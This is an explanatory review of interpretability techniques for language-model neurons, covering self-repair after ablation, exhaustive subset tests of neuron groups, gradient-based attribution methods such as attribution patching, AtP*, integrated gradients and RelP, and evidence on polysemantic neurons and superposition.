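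This was partly because when McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly disables units during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

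Rushing and Nanda (2024) repeated the measurement with single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using several model families, including Pythia (a set of open research models), GPT-2 and Llama. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers on ordinary text, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the lost direct effect.

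Some of this repair is a by-product of the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after an ablation, as Gemma's extra normalisation does. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, which amplifies everything else. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

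where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a head that contributed 0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The same formula holds for a logit difference. With a difference of 4 in place of the logit, the fall is 0.43, so this artefact does less harm when the metric is a modest logit difference.

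Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. For one Pythia head, on the tokens where it mattered most, the residual stream shrank 91% of the time under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and always under zero ablation. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation at its recorded value.

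Individual neurons do some of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a late attention head and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Many such neurons normally suppress the correct token and suppress it less once the head is ablated. The neurons involved also differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. A neuron that appears harmful in an intact model may therefore be responding to another component, and its effect may disappear without that component. Both studies ablated layers or heads, so their percentages do not estimate how far a model compensates for the loss of one neuron.

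A related process occurs in models without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the angle between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). This opposition came mainly from the MLPs. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

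To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition. Removing it made the next layer write in the missing direction, most strongly in early layers, although they caution that this could be a separate form of self-repair. They also found that a layer cancels some directions from the previous layer almost completely and reinforces others by about half. A strongly active neuron could therefore have almost no net effect if it writes in a direction that the next layer cancels. Patrawala and colleagues did not test individual neurons, but the pattern is absent in GPT-2, so ablation effects there may not match those in newer model families.

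### Measuring every subset of a neuron group

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural networks are already clean*, arguing that many individual MLP neurons are interpretable as they stand. One of its examples is a riddle about *The Lion King*, which Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment but notes that it doesn't show whether the model needed all 18 neurons, whether other neurons would have had the same effect, or whether the group affects other questions. Goodfire also does not specify in the essay how it removed the neurons.

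In a single-author preprint, Yavuz studied smaller groups in smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For each question, Yavuz ranked neurons with a fast gradient-based estimate, measured the actual effects of the top-ranked ones, and selected the six with the largest measured effects plus the next six by the estimate. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt and measured the change in the logit difference, which the preprint calls the margin.

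**Capital cities.** The first experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two lettered options such as Paris and Stockholm. Zero-ablating the 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Each subset of the selected neurons had an effect almost exactly equal to the sum of its neurons' individual effects (R² = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacted measurably. The ranking of the subsets stayed nearly the same on rephrased questions. On ten new questions, ablating the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%.

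Other interventions did not support the usual reading of these results, that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced the activations with values from other capital questions, the margin moved by about 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Mean ablation had equally little effect. The neurons had a typical activation of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions, so they closely resembled the constant neuron in the first table. The model depended on their steady output, but that output contained no detectable information about any particular capital. The output may have been related to the two-option format, but resampling could not reveal this because every question shared that format.

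The second experiment used 20 two-hop questions, which require an intermediate step. For example, the answer to "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" is "Scar", and the intermediate step, or bridge, is "Simba". Yavuz also wrote the first step as a separate question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the neurons represent the bridge, copying 12 activations from that question into the two-hop question should move the model towards "Simba".

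Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered almost all the single steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first phrasing. The analysis includes only questions on which a model got both steps and the combination right with a margin of at least 1. An answer "flips" when the margin turns negative, meaning the bridge outscores the correct answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
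|---|---|---|---|
| Questions analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips, 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flips, 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Fit of a scaled additive model (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
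| Interacting pairs | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Median drop on the group's own question, in clean margins | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median drop on other questions, in clean margins | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The count of generated answers includes some ambiguous ones. For example, with the patch, Qwen answers the Beatles question with "Liverpool, England", which starts with the bridge but also contains the correct answer, "England".

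Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so it did more than damage the model. Yavuz also selected a separate group of neurons by zero ablation, and setting those to zero lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. However, part of the patching effect did not depend on the right bridge. When Yavuz gave the patching group activations from a different two-hop question, the margin still fell by 0.85 to 0.92 of its clean value, about half the full effect.

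The patch might instead give the model a general signal to stop after the first step. If so, patching the Lion King neurons with activations from another question's first step should make the model stop there too. For example, it should answer "France" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Such transfers had little effect in any of the three families. The same neurons did work on rephrasings of their own question, where the ranking of subsets was almost unchanged (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). This is the study's best evidence that the groups are specific to their questions.

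Flipping the answer rarely took all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and the effect grew gradually with each added neuron. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, as measured by the margin. Yavuz did not confirm these pairs by generating text, and the four-neuron subsets that did produce "Simba" in Qwen all shared the same two neurons.

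Disjoint subsets may look like evidence of a backup mechanism, but simple addition can produce them too. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by exactly 1. With a margin of 2.5, any three flip the answer, so the group divides into four separate flipping subsets. With a margin of 7.5, it takes eight, and any two sets of eight share at least four neurons. The data fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight. On the seven questions common to all three models, disjoint subsets were rarest in Qwen (one question, against four in Llama and five in Gemma), but Qwen also had the largest margins. The difference may therefore reflect confidence and not architecture. (Whole circuits can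 have interchangeable alternatives as well, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models.)

Yavuz may have found few interactions partly because he or she selected neurons mainly for their individual effects, which tends to exclude neurons that matter only in combination. The second experiment could also have missed weaker interactions because it ran in bfloat16, with a measurement error of up to 0.5 logits. On average, the effect of a subset was about 80% of what its members' separate effects would predict, which indicates mild overlap.

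The study is a pilot, with at most 11 questions per model. It does not test Goodfire's 18 neurons or any model close to 32 billion parameters, or trace how the selected neurons connect to the rest of the network. Its claims about necessity and uniqueness apply only within the 12 selected neurons, so a subset of four that flips the answer is not the model's minimal circuit for the question.

### Controls for a claim about neurons

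The usual control is a random group with the same number of neurons in each layer and the same intervention. A selected group can easily have a larger effect than this control, because most neurons do very little on any one prompt. Yavuz drew one random group per question, but drawing many is better. With 20 random groups, a selected group that was no better than random would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest effect. Matching the groups on activation size makes the test stricter still. In the capitals experiment, Yavuz also compared the selected neurons with others that were highly active but had low estimated effects.

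Resampling activations from prompts with the same format but different content tests whether the activations contain anything specific to the question, which a random-neuron control cannot test. If resampling has no effect, the neurons may still matter, but not for the content that varied. If the correct answer's score falls and no particular alternative rises, disruption is the more likely explanation. The strongest evidence of question-specific information is a shift towards the source prompt's answer, especially if other source prompts produce shifts towards their own answers.

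Held-out prompts show whether a group of neurons works only on the wording used to select it. The researcher fixes the group first, then tests it on new phrasings and on different questions. The expected result on different questions depends on the claim. A group that supposedly represents *The Lion King* should have no effect on a question about the Eiffel Tower, while one that supposedly retrieves capitals should affect every capital. The neurons in the capitals experiment did affect every capital, yet they carried no information specific to any of them, so testing for transfer can't replace resampling.

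Subset tests show how much of the group is needed to produce the effect. The number of subsets doubles with each added neuron, so Goodfire's 18 neurons would need 262,144 runs per prompt, and a complete search is impossible for a circuit of 200. For larger groups, a researcher can remove one neuron at a time, sample random subsets of each size, or repeatedly split the group into random halves and test each half. Yavuz recommends reporting the clean margin with the results, since a group that flips an answer with a margin of 1 may barely affect an answer with a margin of 8.

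## Estimating the effect of every neuron with gradients

Controls like these test a group of neurons that the researcher has already chosen. Patching every neuron in turn to choose that group is rarely practical in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate every neuron's effect at once, then patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

### Attribution patching

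The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly and everything downstream recomputes. A single backward pass, the computation that developers use to train models, gives this rate for every neuron at every token position. Suppose a neuron has activation $h$ in the clean run and $h'$ in the corrupted run, and let $m(h')$ be the metric after patching $h'$ into the clean run. A first-order Taylor expansion around $h$ gives

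$$m(h') \approx m(h) + (h'-h)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

so the drop in the metric is roughly the change in activation times the gradient:

$$m(h) - m(h') \approx (h-h')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated drop is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Neel Nanda proposed this method, called attribution patching, in 2022.

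The value of $h'$ determines which intervention the formula approximates. Setting it to 0 gives $h\,\partial m/\partial h$, which estimates the effect of zero ablation. This estimate can also give a constant neuron a high score. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used such a score on ten million prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. It set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

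### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose the metric is $\min(h, 1)$, and $h$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The true drop is 1. The metric is flat around 3, so the gradient there and the estimate are both 0. An estimate from the gradient at 0 would be 3, three times the true drop.

For neurons, scoring the activation instead of the readings that feed it avoids part of this problem. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's second reading is 1 in both runs, and its gate reading is −6 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run. SiLU is almost flat at −6, so the gradient there gives a predicted change in activation of −0.11, but the actual change is 2.87. Scoring the activation uses its actual values in both runs, so the gradient approximates only the downstream computation. The metric can also saturate.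 The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which is only 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Using logit difference as the metric avoids this saturation.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified saturation as a common cause of false negatives, meaning components with large effects but small estimates. The worst cases in attention were queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax that computes attention weights. They also described cancellation between paths, which self-repair creates. Suppose a neuron directly adds 2.0 to the metric but also causes a later layer to subtract 1.8, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

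Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after them. To handle cancellation, it uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the indirect effect passes only through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives 2.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.02. The total is 2.16, which GradDrop divides by 9 (one less than the number of layers) to get 0.24, enough to rank the neuron about where it should be.

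Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B with prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", and GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. Of the three they highlighted, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as the cancellation account predicts. The third had no direct effect, so only cancellation between indirect paths could explain the false negative. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop. For neurons, they therefore recommended AtP\* for a single prompt pair and plain attribution patching for a larger set.

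### Integrated gradients

Another way to handle saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the two activations. Integrated gradients, in the version that Marks and colleagues applied to activations, is

$$\text{IG}(h) = (h-h')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h'+\alpha(h-h')}d\alpha \;\approx\; (h-h')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h_i}$$

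where the points $h_i$ are spread evenly along the path. In the $\min(h,1)$ example, the gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 recovers the true effect of 1. The result depends slightly on where the points fall. Arora and colleagues place them at the end of each of ten steps, here 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0. Three of those gradients are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 0.9.

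If only one neuron's activation changes along the path, the integral exactly equals that neuron's patching effect, but this requires a separate set of passes for each neuron. To save passes, implementations usually change a whole layer's activations at once. A variant called IG-inputs changes the token embeddings instead, which changes the activations of every neuron in the model.

These versions score redundant neurons differently. In the earlier OR circuit, the logit difference is 4 × min(A + B, 1) and both neurons go from 0 to 1. If A moves while B stays at 1, the gradient is 0 throughout, so A scores 0, which matches the effect of actually knocking out A alone. If both move together, the gradient is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 2. These scores add up to 4, the effect of knocking out both neurons, but neither score matches the effect of patching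 one neuron alone.

### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs a new one for every step. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. For a model like Llama, the procedure is as follows.

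1. Run the model normally on both prompts and record the activations.
2. Start a backward pass from the metric. At each normalisation, treat the denominator as a constant, fixed at its value in the clean run.
3. At each activation function, write $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and hold $\sigma(z)$ constant. The function then acts as multiplication by a fixed number.
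4. In each attention head, hold the attention weights constant, so that the head computes a fixed weighted sum.
5. Where a gated MLP multiplies its two readings, halve the gradient that flows back to each of them (the half rule).
6. Multiply each neuron's resulting coefficient $\rho$ by its change in activation, giving the score $(h-h')\,\rho$.

The frozen factor in step 3 is $\text{SiLU}(z)/z$, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. This equals the average gradient between 0 and $z$, which integrated gradients would need many steps to approximate. For $\min(h,1)$ at $h=3$, the same method gives a slope of 1/3 and an estimate of 1 from a single evaluation. However, the line always starts at the origin, so the estimate can be wrong when the corrupted activation is not 0. If it were 1, the true effect would be 0, but the estimate would be (3 − 1) × 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

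Freezing also makes the scores add up from layer to layer when the baseline is zero. In a linear operation $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, so the products of input and gradient add up to the output. With the factors in steps 2 to 4 held constant, the only nonlinear operation left is the product in the gated MLP. For a gate reading of 3 and a second reading of 2, $\sigma(3)$ is 0.953 and the activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2 = 5.72. Input times gradient gives 5.72 for each reading, so the total is twice the activation. Halving both scores corrects this. Without the half rule, the score of a path through ten gated MLPs would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large.

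With the rule, the scores of one layer's neurons, plus the scores of whatever bypasses them in the residual stream, add up to the metric. The sum is not exact in models with bias terms, such as GPT-2, because the biases account for part of the output. It is also not exact for differences between two prompts, because the frozen factors come from only one of them.

Step 4 treats attention weights as constants, so the estimate omits a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. A neuron that worked like the S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit would score zero along the path through those weights. Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues listed this rule but did not use it in their experiments.

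### Adapting RelP to Gemma

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the same rules to Gemma 2 2B as to Qwen2. They froze the normalisation and activation functions and used the half rule, and they list no separate rule for Gemma's caps. Readers can tell from Gemma's architecture what they would need to change in code written for Llama.

- **Activation function.** For GeGLU, the frozen factor is $\text{GELU}(z)/z$ in place of $\sigma(z)$.
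- **Extra normalisation.** The code must also freeze the denominator of the RMSNorm that follows each attention and MLP layer, and keep the gain $1+\gamma$ as a fixed multiplier.
- **Output cap.** The simplest solution is to compute the metric from the logits before the cap. Otherwise, one can freeze the ratio of capped to raw logit. A raw logit of 24 becomes 19.9 after the cap, a ratio of 0.83, whereas the ordinary gradient of the cap at that point is only 0.56.
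- **Attention.** Gemma 2's cap on attention scores and Gemma 3's normalisation of queries and keys both come before the attention weights. Freezing the weights therefore covers them, but a version that leaves the weights free must pass gradients through these operations.

Because the extra normalisation is frozen, a RelP score leaves out how neurons rescale one another through the shared denominator. A real patch includes this effect, so the two can differ more in Gemma when a patch changes much of a layer's output.

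A toy model provides a more general argument against freezing normalisation for single neurons. The model only divides a vector by its length, and Kramár and colleagues used it to compare ordinary gradients with gradients that hold the length constant. Freezing the length made estimates more accurate when the patch turned the vector by more than 60 degrees, but usually made them less accurate when the patch was small. For example, if a neuron lengthens the vector (10, 0) to (10.5, 0), the normalised output stays at (1, 0). The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but the frozen version predicts (1.05, 0). A single neuron's patch is usually small, so any advantage of RelP for single neurons probably comes from its other rules.

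### Scores for connections between neurons

A circuit also needs edges, and gradients can score these too. For a source neuron $s$ and a later target neuron $t$, Arora and colleagues compute

$$E_{s \to t} = h_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s}, \qquad \text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{E_{s \to t}}{h_t}\,R_t$$

where the derivative follows the RelP rules, with a baseline of zero, and $R_t$ is the target's own score. The first quantity is the part of the target's activation that comes from the source. The flow converts it into a share of the metric. For example, if the source has activation 2 and the derivative is 1.5, the source supplies 3 units. If the target's activation is 5 and its score is 1.0, the flow is 3/5 × 1.0 = 0.6. Dividing by $h_t$ also takes care of signs: if the source supplies −3 units of an activation of −5, the flow is still 0.6.

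If neuron A feeds B, and both feed C, the ordinary derivative from A to C includes the path through B, which the edges A → B and B → C already describe. Arora and colleagues therefore block the gradient through the MLP layers between source and target, leaving only direct connections and those that run through attention. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they scored up to 500,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons. Keeping roughly 100,000 edges gave faithfulness above 80%. The method beat IG-inputs and RelP without the block.

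Kramár and colleagues point out that an edge into a neuron can saturate even when the node score does not, because the source affects the target through the target neuron's activation function. They therefore use the gradient only to estimate how the target's pre-activation changes, then recompute the activation exactly. For a gated neuron, this would mean estimating the changes in both readings and recomputing their product.

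### Agreement with real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with real patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. The table shows the correlations for six of the models. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
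| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

These results are for the outputs of whole layers, which change far more under patching than a single neuron does. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching is especially unreliable for the first MLP layer, whose ablation reverses the model's preference on this task. A few extreme values can dominate a correlation, so this layer alone may account for much of the gap. Plain gradients did well on Gemma's MLP layers, which left RelP little room for improvement. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model tested. Because no other model was close to that size, it isn't clear whether scale or something specific to Qwen2-7B was responsible.

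The most direct evidence on single neurons concerns plain gradients. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons individually in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and compared the neurons' true ranking by effect with several estimates. Attribution patching found the most important neurons more efficiently than the gradient-free methods they tried, such as patching random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. They evaluated only the rankings, so the study doesn't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. In a separate test on attention components, estimates were notably worse for restoring clean activations than for inserting corrupted ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

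The evidence that RelP scores individual neurons accurately is indirect. When Arora and colleagues selected neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP produced more faithful circuits than ten-step integrated gradients did for circuits of the same size. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also saw an improvement for neuron circuits in Pythia-70M. Both tests ran the original model with real ablations, but they evaluated the selected neurons as a set, which can perform well even if many individual scores are wrong.

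On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), RelP had no overall advantage over plain gradients. The benchmark scores edges between attention heads and whole MLP layers, so it doesn't test neurons either. Its error measure averages the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues report these averages over five tasks in Llama 3.1:

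| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| RelP, best variant | 0.08 |
| Plain gradients on edges | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs on edges | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, for edges | 0.16 |
| Plain gradients on nodes | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.74 |

RelP was better on the harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18), and plain gradients were better on the easier ones (0.11 against 0.15). Scoring edges instead of nodes made a much larger difference than the choice of method.

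Shilov and colleagues tested whether plain gradients could recover 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Feucht and colleagues had identified, using a different method, as taking part in addition. The model also uses some of these neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues ran 256 prompts of each type, scored every neuron in the layer by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top token's log probability, and took the 40 with the highest average scores.

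| Prompts | Known neurons | Recovered in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would include on average fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons. The gradient's top 40 still left out 11 of the 28. The other 23 neurons in the top 40 could be false positives, or they could affect the answer without meeting the original method's criteria. The list of 28 didn't come from patching every neuron, so the check measures only agreement between two methods. It also covered only one layer, which was already known to matter.

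Shilov and colleagues used eight scores to find groups of neurons that often rank highly together, then tested the groups by ablation. Groups found with activation times gradient passed the tests on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the gradient alone. Strong activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons affect the output, since groups found with the three scores that used activation without a gradient passed on only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly below the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members.

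### Estimating first, then intervening

Because the estimates are fast but sometimes wrong, Kramár and colleagues recommend using them as a filter. The researcher ranks all neurons by estimated effect, then patches them one at a time from the top of the list. Patching exposes false positives, so they do little harm beyond wasting runs. False negatives are more serious because a neuron far down the list never gets patched.

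Kramár and colleagues check for large effects that the gradient estimates missed by patching random subsets of the remaining neurons. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect still missing, at a chosen confidence level. The test assumes effects are roughly additive, so it can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

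The same approach works for edges, the connections between components. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-Neo-125M with five-step integrated gradients, then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 85% of the model's performance under real patching. The resulting circuits contained at most 5% of the edges.

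Verifying neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that are redundant with each other. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They removed nearly all other MLP neurons from the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 after removing any one of them, and 4.56 after removing all six. Researchers therefore also need to patch the top-ranked neurons together before discarding those with small individual effects.

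## Polysemantic neurons: how common they are and what they do to patching results

Patching can confirm that a group of neurons affects an answer, but it doesn't show what those neurons represent. Researchers usually take that from a label, a short description of the text that activates a neuron. If the neuron also responds to something unrelated, the label may not apply to the prompt under study. For years, many researchers assumed that neurons in language models normally respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function.

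### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. This is an observation, and it depends partly on what the observer recognises as related. Superposition is a hypothesis about how a model stores features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Under this hypothesis, the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers often take polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition, but an Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the two, and each can occur without the other.

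Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer with two neurons and two features, for example, French text might produce the activations (0.7, 0.7) and legal text (0.7, −0.7). These two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read either feature without interference from the other. Neuron 1 is still polysemantic because it has the same activation for both features.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary has about 31 times as many tokens as its residual stream has coordinates, so the vectors for different tokens have to overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore examined the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they found that the models represent every token, with overlaps that shrink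 as the stream gets wider. This is good evidence of superposition, but it provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons have one meaning or several.

The two ideas are more closely linked inside an MLP layer. If two neurons represent three features, at least one neuron must respond to more than one of them. But few people would call that neuron polysemantic if the features it responds to are related.

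### Three features in two neurons

An invented layer shows what this does to a patching experiment. Its two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- French text: (1, 0)
- baseball: (−0.5, 0.87)
- contracts: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. This works exactly when only one feature is present. English text about baseball gives dot products of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only the baseball feature registers. For French text about baseball, the two features' activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

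Now a researcher labels neuron 1 "French", because French text activates it most strongly, and patches it on an English prompt about baseball.

| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Baseball reading | Contracts reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Copy neuron 1 from a French prompt | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
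| Copy both neurons from a French prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero reproducibly weakens the baseball reading by a quarter. The neuron matters here because a negative activation is part of how the layer represents baseball. A reader who relied on the neuron's French label could wrongly conclude that the model uses information about French to answer a question about baseball.

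Copying neuron 1 from a French prompt has a larger effect, but it both inserts French at full strength and removes most of the baseball signal, so the researcher can't tell which change altered the answer. Changing neuron 1 by any amount $\delta$ changes the three readings by $\delta$, $-0.5\delta$ and $-0.5\delta$, so no change to this neuron alone can move only the baseball reading.

Copying both neurons avoids the problem, since the readings then exactly match those of the French prompt. A whole group can therefore carry a clear signal even if none of its members has a clear label. Faithfulness and completeness don't depend on labels either, so a circuit full of polysemantic neurons can score well on both. But polysemanticity weakens the explanation of what each neuron contributes. One proposed remedy is to intervene on learned features, such as those of an SAE, which are meant to recover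 directions like the one for baseball.

### The evidence up to 2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that superposition can arise when small networks are trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active, but when features were rarely active, they stored more than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. The experiments did not establish how much superposition real language models contain.

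In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features using only a few neurons at a time, in seven language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features seemed to depend on combinations of polysemantic neurons, but middle layers had neurons that appeared to be dedicated to a single feature of the context, such as the language of the text.

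OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) reported the most discouraging result. GPT-4 read passages alongside a GPT-2 XL neuron's activations and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the neuron's score was essentially the correlation between predicted and real activations. On a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron, 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7. On random passages alone, 0.2% did.

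### The claim that most neurons have one main job

Cammarata's 2026 estimates count neuron poles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata's essay, describes a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A gated neuron has two poles because it can be strongly active in either direction. A neuron with two unrelated functions, one when its activation is positive and one when it is negative, therefore has two clean poles.

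From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond weakly to a few closely connected things. He puts the share with two related jobs at around 7%, and the share he can't yet explain at 2–4%. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. Cammarata reports similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3, and in both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

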